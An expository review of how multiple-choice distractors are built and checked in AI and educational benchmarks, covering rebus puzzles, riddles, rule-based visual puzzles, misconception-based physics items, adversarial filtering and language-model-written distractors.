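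### Choosing the distractors

The program compares the visible elements of each puzzle with every other phrase and compound word on its lists, and takes the three with the highest scores:

score = 0.8 × Jaccard overlap + 0.2 × cosine similarity

The first term measures shared words, and the second uses embeddings to measure closeness in meaning. Kraaijveld and colleagues gave shared words the larger weight because a test-taker works from the words in the picture. They kept the second term for puzzles whose visible words appear too rarely or too often in the lists for shared words to be useful in finding good distractors.

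The picture for "pull the wool over eyes" has three elements, PULL, WOOL and IIII. The table shows scores for two possible distractors. The cosines are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out "the", which isn't in the picture either.

| Candidate | Jaccard overlap | Assumed cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull the strings | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| hoodwink | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

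"Pull the strings" ranks first because it shares one of four distinct words, although "hoodwink" is much closer in meaning. No synonym could score higher without sharing a word. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a phrase with no shared words scores at most 0.2, and "pull the strings" gets that much from its overlap alone. Meaning therefore matters mostly when candidates have about the same overlap or none at all.

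This is a sensible priority for a rebus. A synonym like "hoodwink" could be a correct answer in a vocabulary question, but it is wrong here because nothing in the picture stands for it. For the same reason, almost nobody would be tempted to choose it.

The formula can produce excellent items. One has the options "as for", "as of", "as to" and "as in", with "as for" as the key. Under the program's rules, the picture should show AS four times. Every option contains AS, so matching words does not help. The test-taker has to count the copies and realize that "four" sounds like "for". Another item has the same four options, but the key is "as to", so AS should appear twice.

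### When matching words is enough

Another item has the key "a small step for man" and these distractors:

- giant step
- one step at a time
- step on someone's toes

Under the rules, the picture should show a small step and four men, because "for" sounds like "four". All four options mention a step, but only the key mentions a man. Someone who recognizes a step and a man can pick the key without noticing that the step is small or that there are four men, the details that make the picture a puzzle.

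"A giant step for man" would have been a much better distractor, because it has the same nouns and differs only in the size of the step. The formula would probably have ranked it higher too, since its overlap with the visible words is 1/2, compared with 1/3 or less for the three distractors above. But the program can only select from the phrase lists, and this phrase was probably not on them.

The key has a built-in advantage because it accounts for every element in the picture, while a distractor only has to overlap more than the other phrases on the lists. Kraaijveld and colleagues report that 92.34% of the items have distractors containing visible words. In the other 77 items (7.66%), no distractor contains a visible word, so recognizing a single word can be enough to find the key.

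However, the 92.34% includes items like the one about the small step. A more informative figure would be the share of items in which some distractor matches as many visible elements as the key does, but the paper does not report it. Selecting the most complex puzzles may have made the problem worse, because about three quarters of the puzzles have two or three main elements, and an existing phrase is less likely to contain two particular words than one.

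#### What the models' scores suggest

Kraaijveld and colleagues tested models with four prompts, each giving more information than the last. The first only asked which phrase the image conveyed. The second explained what a rebus is, the third added a description of each element, and the fourth added the relations between elements, such as "above". Mistral 7B, a small language model that cannot process images, received only the written description.

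| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o, text puzzles | GPT-4o, icon puzzles | Mistral 7B, text puzzles | Mistral 7B, icon puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 75.8% | 76.4% | – | – |
| + what a rebus is | 80.9% | 83.3% | – | – |
| + elements | 90.6% | 93.6% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| + relations | 90.9% | 93.2% | 75.3% | 76.8% |

Describing the elements raised GPT-4o's score by about ten points, while adding their relations changed almost nothing. Kraaijveld and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on the elements rather than on their arrangement. We would expect this if word matching solves most items, but GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence for it. GPT-4o always had the picture, so it may already have detected which word was above which. Its scores were also above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

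The descriptions also revealed part of the answer. The description for "pull the wool over eyes" included the fact that IIII sounds like "eyes". The one for "blueprints" included the text PRINT and the color blue, which together are nearly the whole answer. When GPT-4o had to write its own description of the elements first, it scored 81.3% on text puzzles and 79.2% on icon puzzles, no better overall than without a description.

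Mistral's scores are more informative because it had no picture from which to work out the arrangement. It chose the correct answer in 71% of text puzzles and 74% of icon puzzles when given only the elements, far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini, working from the pictures, scored 74% and 78%. Adding the relations raised Mistral's scores by only three to five points. Most items therefore do not require a test-taker to understand where things are in the picture. The task still involved more than matching words, since the descriptions included colors, sizes and sound-alikes.

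Two other results fit the same explanation. CLIP, an older model that only rates how well a text matches an image, chose the key in 56% of text puzzles and 53% of icon puzzles. On text puzzles, GPT-4o did best where a relational rule applied and worst where an individual rule did, a gap of 18 points. Relational rules need at least two elements, which gives a test-taker more words to match. The puzzles differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

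Easy distractors cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a similar pattern appears in a test without answer options. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked three models for free answers to 100 rebus puzzles. Adding a description of what was in the picture raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points, while a further hint about the kind of trick involved changed it by between −2 and +5 points. So part of GPT-4o's gain on COLUMBUS may reflect trouble reading the pictures. The two tests are not exactly parallel, since the descriptions in *AhaPro* could also mention where things were.

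Kraaijveld and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They call for more puzzles that word matching cannot easily solve, and suggest using synonyms and related concepts.

### When two phrases fit one picture

A rebus is more likely to be ambiguous when a distractor is a variant of the key phrase than when it is a synonym. One COLUMBUS item has the key "bee in bonnet" and the distractor "bee in one's bonnet". The rules should produce a picture of a bee inside a bonnet. A solver could justify either option, and might well prefer the distractor because it is the usual form of the idiom.

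In another puzzle, the correct answer is "at the receiving end" and the distractor is "on the receiving end". The program ignores the word "at", so nothing in the picture represents it. A test-taker who knew the rules could argue that "on" should have put one element above another, but the instructions do not explain the rules.

The paper contains an exact definition that could help to find such items. If *c* is the key, *r* is the chosen option and *R* is the set of rules that turns a phrase into a picture, then a response is correct when

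*R*(*r*) = *R*(*c*)

An option is correct if the rules turn it into the same picture as the key. The program could apply this test to every distractor and replace any that match. Kraaijveld and colleagues do not report doing so.

The paper describes only a minimal filter, which compares the distractors with one another but not with the key. If two distractors differ only by a word that triggers no rule, as "fresh start" and "a fresh start" do, the program replaces one. Three annotators also checked 100 of the pictures and judged that 98% had all the necessary elements, but this check covered the stems, not the options.

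The filter missed some obvious pairs. The distractors for "big brother" are "big talk", "everyone and their brother" and "everybody and their brother". The last two mean the same thing, so a test-taker can rule out both. The only other distractor, "big talk", does not contain the only word in the picture.

Comparing pictures would catch some distractors that are also correct answers. The keywords "big", "large", "grand" and "giant" all trigger the same rule, so "big step" and "giant step" would both become STEP in large letters. When more than one rule applies to an element, the program makes a separate puzzle for each, so a phrase can have several pictures. The program would therefore have to check all of a distractor's possible pictures and reject the distractor if *any* of them matches the one in the item.

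Even then, the test would miss some ambiguous items. The word "one's" is not on the list of ignored words, so the program would probably include it in a picture of "bee in one's bonnet". The two pictures would differ, and the distractor would pass. But a person looking at a bee inside a bonnet can't know that the program would have drawn "one's". Comparing what the program would draw therefore doesn't show whether a reasonable person could infer more than one answer from the picture.

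### How common are the two faults?

In *Puzzled by Puzzles*, Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025) write that the distractors in COLUMBUS may be less plausible than handmade ones, which makes some puzzles too easy and others "ambiguously difficult". The items above show that both criticisms have some basis. But Lee and colleagues do not count the faulty items or test the distractors, so they do not show how common either fault is.

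The best evidence on ambiguity is how well people solved the puzzles. Five participants answered 103 of them and scored 98.0% on text puzzles and 93.2% on icon puzzles. If all five answered every one, they got 245 of 250 text answers and 247 of 265 icon answers right.

If two options fit a picture equally well, people should miss the keyed answer about half the time. Based on people's scores, only about 4% of the text puzzles and 14% of the icon puzzles would be ambiguous even if ambiguity caused every error. The 14% figure is probably too high, because people can also misread an icon.

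These estimates are rough because the sample had only 50 text puzzles and 53 icon puzzles, and five answers to the same puzzle give less information than answers to five different ones. People may also agree on the key even when another option is defensible. In the bee item, for example, a participant might choose "bee in bonnet" simply because it has no extra words. Still, scores this high make it unlikely that a large share of the items are ambiguous.

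People's scores on COLUMBUS do not weaken the criticism that its puzzles can be solved by matching words, because people can match words too. Rebus puzzles are often much harder when people have to produce the answer instead of choosing it. Kraaijveld and colleagues cite two psychological studies in which people solved 74.5% and 53.3% of the puzzles. Those studies did not use the COLUMBUS puzzles, so their lower scores do not measure how much the options in COLUMBUS help.

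### Rebus puzzles without options

The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. Several benchmarks ask for the answer to a rebus without offering any options:

- In *REBUS*, Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used 333 handmade puzzles and told the models what category the answer belonged to. Many of the puzzles require knowledge of places, and 28% have a town in Massachusetts as the answer.
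- Lee and colleagues used 432 puzzles from a website for English learners.
- In *Reasoning Riddles*, Movva (2025) used 221 puzzles from Instagram, *Reader's Digest* and Reddit.
- In *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight*, Kasaei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) used 1,164 puzzles and removed ambiguous ones by hand.
- Guo and colleagues used 300 Chinese and 100 English puzzles in their main test, after removing ambiguous puzzles and many of the easy ones.

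| Test | GPT-4o | Best model tested | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraaijveld and colleagues (four options) | 81–83% | GPT-4o, 81–83% | 93–98% |
| Gritsevskiy and colleagues | 42% | GPT-4o, 42% | 82% |
| Lee and colleagues | 19–27% | o3 and o4-mini, about 55% | experts 76–81%, others 16–45% |
| Movva | – | o3, about 76% | – |
| Kasaei and colleagues | – | Qwen 2.5 32B, 8% | – |
| Guo and colleagues | – | Qwen 3.8 Max, 57% | – |

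GPT-4o's score falls from over 80% with options to 42% or less without them. The options can't be credited with the whole difference, because the choice of puzzles also matters a great deal. OpenAI's o3, for example, solved about 55% of one open-answer set and 76% of another. A fair comparison would use the same COLUMBUS pictures with and without the options, but Kraaijveld and colleagues do not report one.

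Lee and colleagues ran something close to this on their own puzzles. They gave CLIP and similar matching models each picture along with the answers to all 432 puzzles, and had the models pick the best match. The original CLIP chose the right answer for 21% of the pictures, and the best of these models did so for 32%. GPT-4o, which was given no options, scored 19% by exact matching and 27% when another model judged its answers. So a model that only matches images to text can do about as well with 431 distractors as a much more capable model that has to produce the phrase. This suggests that options make a rebus considerably easier, although it compares different models rather than the same model with and without options.

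The table is also a poor guide to what current models can do. The COLUMBUS scores are from 2024. Kasaei and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Guo and colleagues have the most recent results, but they ran several leading models with reasoning switched off. In that setting, GPT-5.5 scored 21.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 27.5%.

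Newer models do well on other kinds of puzzles that require free-form answers. On *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles including riddles, ciphers and wordplay, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1%. The best current models would therefore probably do much better on rebus puzzles than GPT-4o did.

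## Can a wrong answer be built from a known mistake?

A writer can create a wrong option by starting from a specific mistake and working out the answer it leads to. For the item "What is 1/2 + 1/3?", the key is 5/6. A student who adds the numerators and the denominators separately gets 2/5. One who multiplies instead of adding gets 1/6, and one who finds the common denominator but leaves the numerators unchanged gets 2/6. All three make good distractors because the writer knows in advance why each is wrong and who would choose it, which a similarity score can't show. A teacher can also tell from a student's choice what to explain again.

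A mistake doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. So whoever builds a distractor from a mistake still has to check that the resulting answer is wrong.

### The cowboy puzzle

Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *BRAINTEASER*, used this approach for riddles that depend on a false assumption. In their main example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday. The solver has to explain how, and the key is "His horse is named Wednesday." To make distractors, the researchers first listed the premises that a reader would accept:

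1. The cowboy rides into town on Friday.
2. He stays in town for two days.
3. He rides out on Wednesday.
4. Wednesday is the third day of the week.
5. Sunday is two days after Friday.

The riddle states the first three premises, and readers supply the other two from common sense. The five can't all be true, because a two-day stay that begins on Friday ends on Sunday. In the keyed answer, Wednesday is a horse, so premise 4 is false.

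Each distractor overturns a different premise. COMET, a language model trained on everyday causes and effects, generated candidates, and people then selected and edited them.

| Option | Premise it overturns |
|---|---|
| His horse is named Wednesday. (key) | 4 |
| While in town, he stays in bed for two days. | 2 |
| Friday and Saturday are holidays. | 5 |
| None of the above. | – |

Jiang and colleagues write that this procedure "guarantees that the distractors are incorrect", because the misleading premise about Wednesday remains in place. But the five premises contradict one another only when all five are combined, so an option that overturns premise 1 could solve the riddle just as well as the key. For example, the cowboy could have arrived on a Monday, riding a horse named Friday, stayed two days, and left on Wednesday, the ordinary third day of the week.

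Whether a distractor is wrong depends on what it puts in place of the premise. "He stays for only one day" also overturns premise 2, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because the cowboy would then leave on Saturday.

The two published distractors don't clearly pass this test. If "stay two days" means only that he stayed in bed for two days, the whole visit could have lasted from Friday to Wednesday. The holidays can also explain the dates if the two days are working days and he also rests on Sunday. The two days are then Monday and Tuesday, and he leaves on Wednesday. That reading is strained, but so is the keyed answer, that Wednesday is the horse's name. Most solvers would still prefer the keyed answer because it explains the riddle's odd wording, so it is the best answer but perhaps not the only defensible one.

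Such cases are probably uncommon, since three experts who answered a sample of the items chose the key about 92% of the time. *SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Jiang, Ilievski and Ma, 2024), a later paper on a competition that used the same items, describes the distractors as overturning "non-central premises". This doesn't solve the problem, because a premise is central only to a particular solution. For example, premise 1 is the central one if the horse is named Friday.

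Listing the premises makes it easier to write a second version of a riddle. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 draft new settings for their riddles, and people then refined the drafts. The cowboy became a pilot who takes off on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands on Tuesday. The correct answer is that the airplane is named Tuesday, and one of the new distractors is a week-long holiday. A model that has memorized the cowboy riddle gets little help from its wording here and has to recognize the same trick.

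### Word puzzles and "None of the above"

BRAINTEASER also contains puzzles about the letters in words. For these, the researchers went back to choosing distractors similar to the key, either its synonyms in WordNet or members of the same Wikipedia category. One puzzle asks which cheese is made backwards. The key is edam, which is "made" spelled backwards, and the distractors are other cheeses, such as mozzarella and cheddar.

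Options closely related to the key are risky in a vocabulary question but safe here, because the puzzle depends on spelling. A program could confirm that a distractor is wrong by reversing its letters. These distractors are also more tempting than a synonym would be in COLUMBUS, since the question asks for a cheese and every option is one. But they don't correspond to different mistakes, because someone who chooses either cheddar or mozzarella has missed the wordplay.

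Every item in both sets also offers "None of the above". The researchers made this option correct in 6% of items by replacing the key with another distractor. That is so few that guessers do better by ignoring the option. Someone who picks at random from the other three will be right 0.94 × 1/3, or 31%, of the time, compared with 25% for someone who picks from all four. The advantage would disappear if "None of the above" were correct in a quarter of the items. Jiang and colleagues report that many competition teams that prompted language models used a similar strategy, in which their systems chose "None of the above" only after failing to settle on one of the other three.

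Items of this kind also depend more on the distractors being wrong, because "None of the above" is correct only if *every* other option is incorrect. If the cowboy item didn't include the horse option, a solver could make a good case for the two days in bed, and the key would then be wrong.

### Breaking one rule at a time

A program that generates puzzles from written rules can make a wrong answer by breaking one of those rules on purpose. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) does this for 6,000 visual puzzles of ten types. Each puzzle has a correct solution and four distractors, and the program makes each distractor by introducing a single error into the solution.

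| Task | Errors that the program introduces |
|---|---|
| Draw a path through a maze with several layers | The path crosses a wall, changes layers without a portal, has a gap or ends at the wrong exit |
| Color a network so that no two neighbors match | Two neighbors match, a color is missing or the number of colors is wrong |
| Complete a grid of shapes | The shape, color, rotation or number of copies is wrong |
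| Draw a solid made of blocks from three flat views | The depth is wrong, a face is missing, there is an extra block or the solid is rotated |

A program can check every step of a path through the maze, and a path that crosses a wall is wrong however many correct paths exist. For TACIT's logic grids, the generator searches for all solutions and keeps only puzzles that have exactly one, so any other grid must be wrong.

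In the block task, a distractor can differ from the stored solution and still be correct. For example, a cube made of eight blocks, two along each edge, looks like a full square from the front, the top and the side. If the program removes one corner block, all three views stay the same because another block fills the gap from each direction, so both solids fit the puzzle. Medeiros uses this kind of ambiguity to make the puzzles harder. To avoid correct distractors, the program would have to work out the three views of each one and reject any that match the views in the question.

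Some tasks have yes-or-no answers, such as whether two networks have the same structure or whether a tangled loop is really knotted. The only possible error is the opposite answer, but every puzzle has four distractors. If the correct answer is "yes" and all four distractors are "no", a test-taker can pick the odd one out without looking at the networks or the loop.

#### When the key is the most typical option

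Distractors that each differ from the key in one way can also give it away, as in the item on local anesthetics. The same thing happens with pictures. *RAVEN* (2019), a well-known benchmark of shape grids, made its distractors by altering attributes of the correct answer. *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition* (2023) gives an example with eight options:

- Seven are squares and one is a triangle.
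- Seven are big and one is small.
- Four are crimson, and the other four each have a different color.

Combining the most common features among the options gives a big crimson square, which is the correct answer. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) describes a model that saw only the options and was nearly perfect on RAVEN.

TACIT's own shape grids probably have the same flaw. The program cycles through four kinds of error to make four distractors, so each kind should appear once. Four of the five options would then have the right shape, four the right color, and so on. Choosing the most common value of each feature would therefore identify the correct answer, although Medeiros argues that superficial matching cannot eliminate distractors with a single error. The paper reports no results for models or people, so it offers no evidence either way.

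Making some distractors from other distractors can make the key harder to identify from the options alone. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022) describes a procedure that starts with the key, changes one attribute to make a second option, then repeatedly picks any existing option and changes it to make another, so the key doesn't have to be the option most like the rest. In I-RAVEN, a related benchmark with new sets of options, the accuracy of models that saw only the options fell to chance.

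A fully balanced set removes the cue but makes the distractors less informative. For example, two shapes, two colors and two sizes give eight combinations, and every feature appears in four of them. Only three of the seven distractors differ from the key in a single feature. The other four differ in two or three features, so choosing one of them doesn't identify a single mistake.

A mathematics item in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) has this balanced design. The options are four equations, which combine two possible errors:

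| | Correct right-hand side | Wrong right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct rate** | 4/25 *m* = 5 (key) | 4/25 *m* = 95 |
| **Inverted rate** | 25/4 *m* = 5 | 25/4 *m* = 95 |

Each rate and each right-hand side appears twice, so counting them doesn't reveal the answer. Two of the distractors each reflect one error. The third, 25/4 *m* = 95, combines both, so the researchers could not trace it to a single wrong step. They worked backwards from existing options to find these errors, with help from a language model, and a human reviewer checked that each wrong step produced the option.

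### Do designed distractors catch the intended mistake?

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) designed distractors around particular confusions. The benchmark has 800 items of eight types, based on psychological tests of visual reasoning. When the task is to find a rotated copy of a shape, for example, the distractor may be a mirror image of the shape. When the task is to picture how a folded sheet with a hole punched through it would look unfolded, the distractor may show the holes in mirrored positions or leave one out. In a task about moving shapes, the distractor may apply the right movement to the wrong shape.

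These templates also need checking, because the mirror image of a symmetrical object is another view of the same object and would be a second correct answer. For shapes made of cubes, a program can rule this out by comparing the shape with its mirror image in all 24 orientations that line up with the grid. A geometric check can't show whether anyone will find the distractor plausible.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether people and models choose a designed distractor more often than other wrong options in rotation and paper folding tasks. Each item had one designed distractor and two other wrong options, so a third of errors would fall on the designed one if wrong answers were chosen at random. In paper folding, people chose it more often than that (*p* = 0.014). In rotation, they also chose it more often, but the result was inconclusive (*p* = 0.073). Models showed no clear preference in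 either task (*p* = 0.52 for folding and 0.44 for rotation).

The models may have been too weak to make the expected mistake. Mistaking a mirror image for a rotation requires some idea of what the rotated shape should look like. GPT-4o scored 33% on rotation and 29% on paper folding, where guessing would give 25%, and most of the other models did about as badly. Errors made by guessing should be spread evenly across the wrong options.

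The results also don't rule out a modest effect. In a separate analysis of the rotation task, the odds that an error fell on the designed distractor were 1.17 times those expected by chance, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 2. The study doesn't show what kinds of errors current models make, because the strongest models it tested were GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Collecting mistakes from people

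A template depends on someone's guess about what mistakes people make. A more direct method is to ask the question without options, collect the wrong answers, and use those as the wrong options.

Scheponik, Golaszewski and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments*, tried making wrong options from people's wrong answers to eight questions, four about digital circuits and four about cybersecurity. They paid each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 25 cents to answer all eight. Then they removed answers that showed no real effort, grouped similar ones, and polished one answer from each of the four largest groups of wrong answers.

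Only 113 of 539 responses were kept. One worker answered a computing question with fashion news, and another defined the "state" of a circuit as "New York". But several others thought a circuit's state was whether it was on or off, and that answer became a distractor.

The work took 4 hours and 25 minutes for the cybersecurity questions and 1 hour and 10 minutes for the circuit questions, or about 42 minutes per question. The traditional process for the cybersecurity test had taken three to five experts several hours per question. This comparison overstates the time the crowd saved, because the experts also wrote the questions.

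Some of the workers' common answers were too good to use as distractors, and the experts had already rejected some of the same ideas while writing the original test. One question asks how a hired security tester could best get a USB stick out of a guarded building unnoticed. The correct answer is to persuade an authorized employee to hand it over. One new distractor is to get a job at the facility, which a security expert might well defend. Another is to turn down the assignment because security is too tight, which isn't a way of getting the stick.

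The workers who gave the answers were also a poor match for the students the tests are meant for, who did better than the workers on every original question. Scheponik and colleagues tried the new distractors on more workers but not on students, so the study doesn't show whether students would find them tempting.

#### Misconceptions in physics

Some physics tests include wrong options that match misconceptions known from interviews. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) reports how two groups of students in Botswana, one of 48 and one of 206, answered one of these tests, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation. For 36 of its items, earlier researchers had identified the option that corresponds to a misconception. On average, 68% of the first group's wrong answers and 65% of the second group's were that option. Each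 item has four to eight wrong options, so a student picking among them at random would choose any given one at most 25% of the time.

This is much stronger evidence than the result for *Mind's Eye*, although it comes from a single university where most students did badly. The years of interviews also made the wrong options useful for teaching, because when two thirds of a class's errors fall on one option, the teacher knows which idea to discuss in the next lesson.

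#### Reusing a list of misconceptions

Once experts have written down the common misconceptions in a subject, a program can use them in many new items. Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Structured Knowledge*, built a *concept map* of high-school physics, a database that breaks the subject into topics and subtopics and lists prerequisites and common misconceptions for each. Their program looks up the relevant entries and gives them to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which writes a question with distractors that target the misconceptions. They compared this method with using the same model alone and with giving it passages from a textbook. Each method produced 250 items, and two experts judged each item.

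| | Model alone | With textbook passages | With concept map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and key scientifically correct | 75.6% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Plausible distractors | 60.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| Distractors match misconceptions or missing prerequisites | 64.0% | 66.8% | 82.8% |
| Not too similar to other questions | 54.8% | 50.0% | 87.6% |
| Meets all quality criteria | 37.6% | 37.2% | 75.2% |

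Much of the concept map's twofold advantage in the last row has little to do with distractors. The program with the map also kept a list of earlier questions and told the model not to repeat them, which probably explains much of its lead in the fourth row. Errors elsewhere also affect the rows about distractors, because the experts stopped judging an item once they found its question or key incorrect. Among items with a correct question and key, 91% had plausible distractors with the concept map, 85% with textbook passages and 80% with the model alone. The map's lead among these items is 6 to 11 points, instead of 14 to 19.

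A test with 145 ninth-grade students gives more direct evidence. The students answered items that the experts had judged correct, and reported which of their answers were guesses. Their guesses were right 37% of the time on items from the model alone, 33% with textbook passages and 28% with the concept map. Blind guessing would give 25%. The difference between the map and the model alone is statistically significant, but the difference between the map and the textbook passages is not. The items with the map may also have been harder for other reasons, such as more demanding questions.

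Even with the map, 12% of the items had an incorrect question or answer key. A model given a list of students' misconceptions can still make its own mistakes.

Researchers are also trying to generate wrong answers without a list of misconceptions written by experts. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), a language model infers the misconceptions behind wrong answers in mathematics and then simulates students who hold them. Of the methods compared, the one that checked these steps for consistency with each other produced the distractors closest to the real ones. But inferring the misconception remained difficult, and training raised the model's score on that task only from 0.178 to 0.204, where 1 is perfect.

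### Cost and range compared with similarity

Similarity methods need little preparation and work wherever there is a dictionary or a collection of texts. Methods based on mistakes first need someone who understands the subject, but they differ in how often that person has to contribute.

| Starting point | Human work | What a wrong choice can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words or texts | Little, apart from checking | Usually only that the test-taker was wrong |
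| Overturned premises | Listing premises and editing options for every riddle | Which assumption the test-taker questioned |
| One broken rule | Writing the generator once | Which rule the test-taker overlooked |
| Wrong answers from a crowd | Sorting and polishing answers for every question | A common error, though its cause may be unclear |
| Misconceptions in a concept map | Building the map once, then checking the items | Which misconception the test-taker may hold |

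Building a generator or a concept map therefore takes a lot of work for a single quiz, but little work per item when it is used for thousands. The extra information in the last column matters most to teachers because they can act on it. A benchmark that reports only the percentage of correct answers doesn't use that information, so the main remaining benefit is that the distractors may be more tempting.

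Building wrong answers from known mistakes also works in fewer subjects. Mazes have rules, and mechanics has well-studied misconceptions, but many subjects have neither. For instance, no rule establishes that a tutor's response to a difficult student is wrong, and several responses may work. *TutorCaseBench*, which uses similarity to find its distractors, makes each good response the correct answer to a separate item with its own distractors. It also excludes candidate distractors from the same study or the same category of student, since a response that helped a similar student might also help this one. This makes a second correct answer less likely, but a response from a very different case could still be correct.

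## Do language models write better distractors?

A language model can write distractors in almost any subject without a dictionary, a rule-based generator or a list of misconceptions. The best are about as tempting as those people write, and some are more tempting. It is less clear how many are actually wrong, because researchers have usually measured difficulty more carefully than correctness.

### Filtering out the obvious fakes

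Early language models wrote clumsy text, so researchers generated far more wrong answers than they needed and kept those that were hardest to recognize as machine-written. *Adversarial filtering* automates this selection. *SWAG* (Rowan Zellers and others, 2018), a test of common sense, introduced the method, and *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test with better models.

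Each of HellaSwag's 70,000 items gives the beginning of a video description or a WikiHow article and asks which of four endings comes next. The key is the real ending, and OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the others. In an item about driving, for example, one distractor suggests stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds. A program selects the distractors in a loop:

1. The language model writes many candidate endings for each item.
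2. The program splits the items at random into two groups and trains a classifier on the first group to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second group, it replaces the generated endings that the classifier easily recognizes with other candidates.
4. It makes a new random split and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Filtering can only select from the endings that the language model wrote. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the endings that an older model had written for SWAG, BERT still picked the real ending about 75% of the time. With GPT's endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from chance.

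However, an ending may fool a classifier because it is a reasonable way to continue the text, which makes it a poor distractor. On the video descriptions, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people got only 60% right. Crowdworkers then rated the endings, and the researchers replaced those that seemed realistic. After several rounds, people scored 94%, and BERT's score had also risen, to about 52% in the finished benchmark. Much of the earlier difficulty had therefore come from "wrong" endings that were not clearly wrong. The researchers also dropped the descriptions on which people agreed least, which probably removed more ambiguous items. Even so, the *BenchMarker* audit by Balepur and colleagues flagged 18% of HellaSwag's items for having more than one correct answer.

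An ending may also fool a classifier only because that classifier misses an obvious sign. SWAG's filter combined four simple models that used features such as length and common words, and filtering lowered their accuracy from 60% to nearly chance. BERT soon scored over 86% on the finished test, and almost 75% when it was given only the endings. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of the generated text, which the simpler models could not do. HellaSwag stayed difficult for longer. BERT scored 47% on it in 2019, while the ten more recent models in the audit averaged 78%. The scores alone don't show whether the newer models have more common sense or are better at spotting machine-written text.

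### Asking for wrong answers

Newer models write fluently enough that researchers often just ask them for distractors. In the simplest prompt, researchers give the model a stem and its key and ask for three plausible wrong answers. In *few-shot prompting*, they add some finished items as examples. Some also ask for the reasoning behind the distractors, hoping the model will start from a mistake someone might make, as a good human writer does.

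*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) compared these prompts on six collections of science, general-knowledge and medical items, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The standard few-shot prompt contained the five items most similar to the new one. Three academics and three doctors rated the distractors for 30 items on scales from 1 to 5.

| Source of the distractors | Relevance | Difficulty | Fluency |
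|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 4.14 | 3.51 | 4.78 |
| Few-shot prompt with reasoning | 3.74 | 3.15 | 4.65 |
| People | 3.73 | 3.28 | 4.58 |

Asking for the reasoning lowered all three ratings, possibly because a model had made up the reasoning in the examples after seeing the finished distractors. The plain few-shot distractors scored higher than the ones people wrote, but 30 items is a small sample. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so we can't conclude much about current models from either result.

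None of the ratings measured only whether a distractor was wrong. The fluency scale covered both validity and duplicates. Such a scale can miss distractors that are arguably correct, as in an item that asks for the common name of H₂O. The human-written distractors are "hydrogen", "air" and "oxygen". GPT-3.5 produced "hydrogen peroxide", "carbon dioxide" and "ammonia" from the plain prompt, and "oxygen", "hydrogen" and "carbon" when it also gave its reasoning. All of these are clearly wrong. But Mistral, another language model, suggested "steam" and "ice". "Water" is still the best answer, but a chemist could defend the other two because they are also H₂O.

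### Training for a chosen difficulty

A teacher may want easy distractors for beginners and hard ones for advanced students, but asking a language model for them works poorly. Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, had GPT-4o write an easy and a hard distractor for English gap-filling questions. GPT-4o then ranked the easy distractor, the hard one and one from the original exam by how well each fitted the gap. Only 34% of the "easy" distractors ranked as the easiest of the three, about what chance would produce.

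Kang and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, on distractors that they had already sorted by difficulty. The questions came from Chinese middle and high school exams and had only three distractors each, so the researchers first had to make more:

1. One model imitated the exam's distractors. Another, which they had trained to give correct answers, read each passage with its most important words deleted and so produced wrong but related answers.
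2. A grammar checker and GPT-4o mini removed candidates that were ungrammatical or might be correct.
3. Six small models scored how likely each remaining candidate was to pass for the answer. The top third became the hard distractors and the bottom third the easy ones.

Training helped. GPT-4o ranked 64% of the new model's easy distractors as the easiest and 73% of its hard ones as the hardest.

Five learners of English then answered 50 questions, each with the key and three distractors, one original, one easy and one hard. Half the questions used distractors from the training data, and half used new ones from the trained model. The learners picked the hard distractor as the answer 8.6% of the time, the original 1.6% and the easy one 0.2%. The difference between the hard and original distractors is large, but if each learner answered every question, it comes from only about 21 choices of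 the hard one and 4 of the original.

The gap almost disappeared among ten proficient speakers, who chose the hard distractor 9.4% of the time and the original 7.0%. They also chose the key less often than the learners did (83.2% compared with 89.6%), although a good distractor should attract weak test-takers more than strong ones. The learners may not have been weaker, because Kang and colleagues recruited both groups online and sorted them by years of using English, not by a test.

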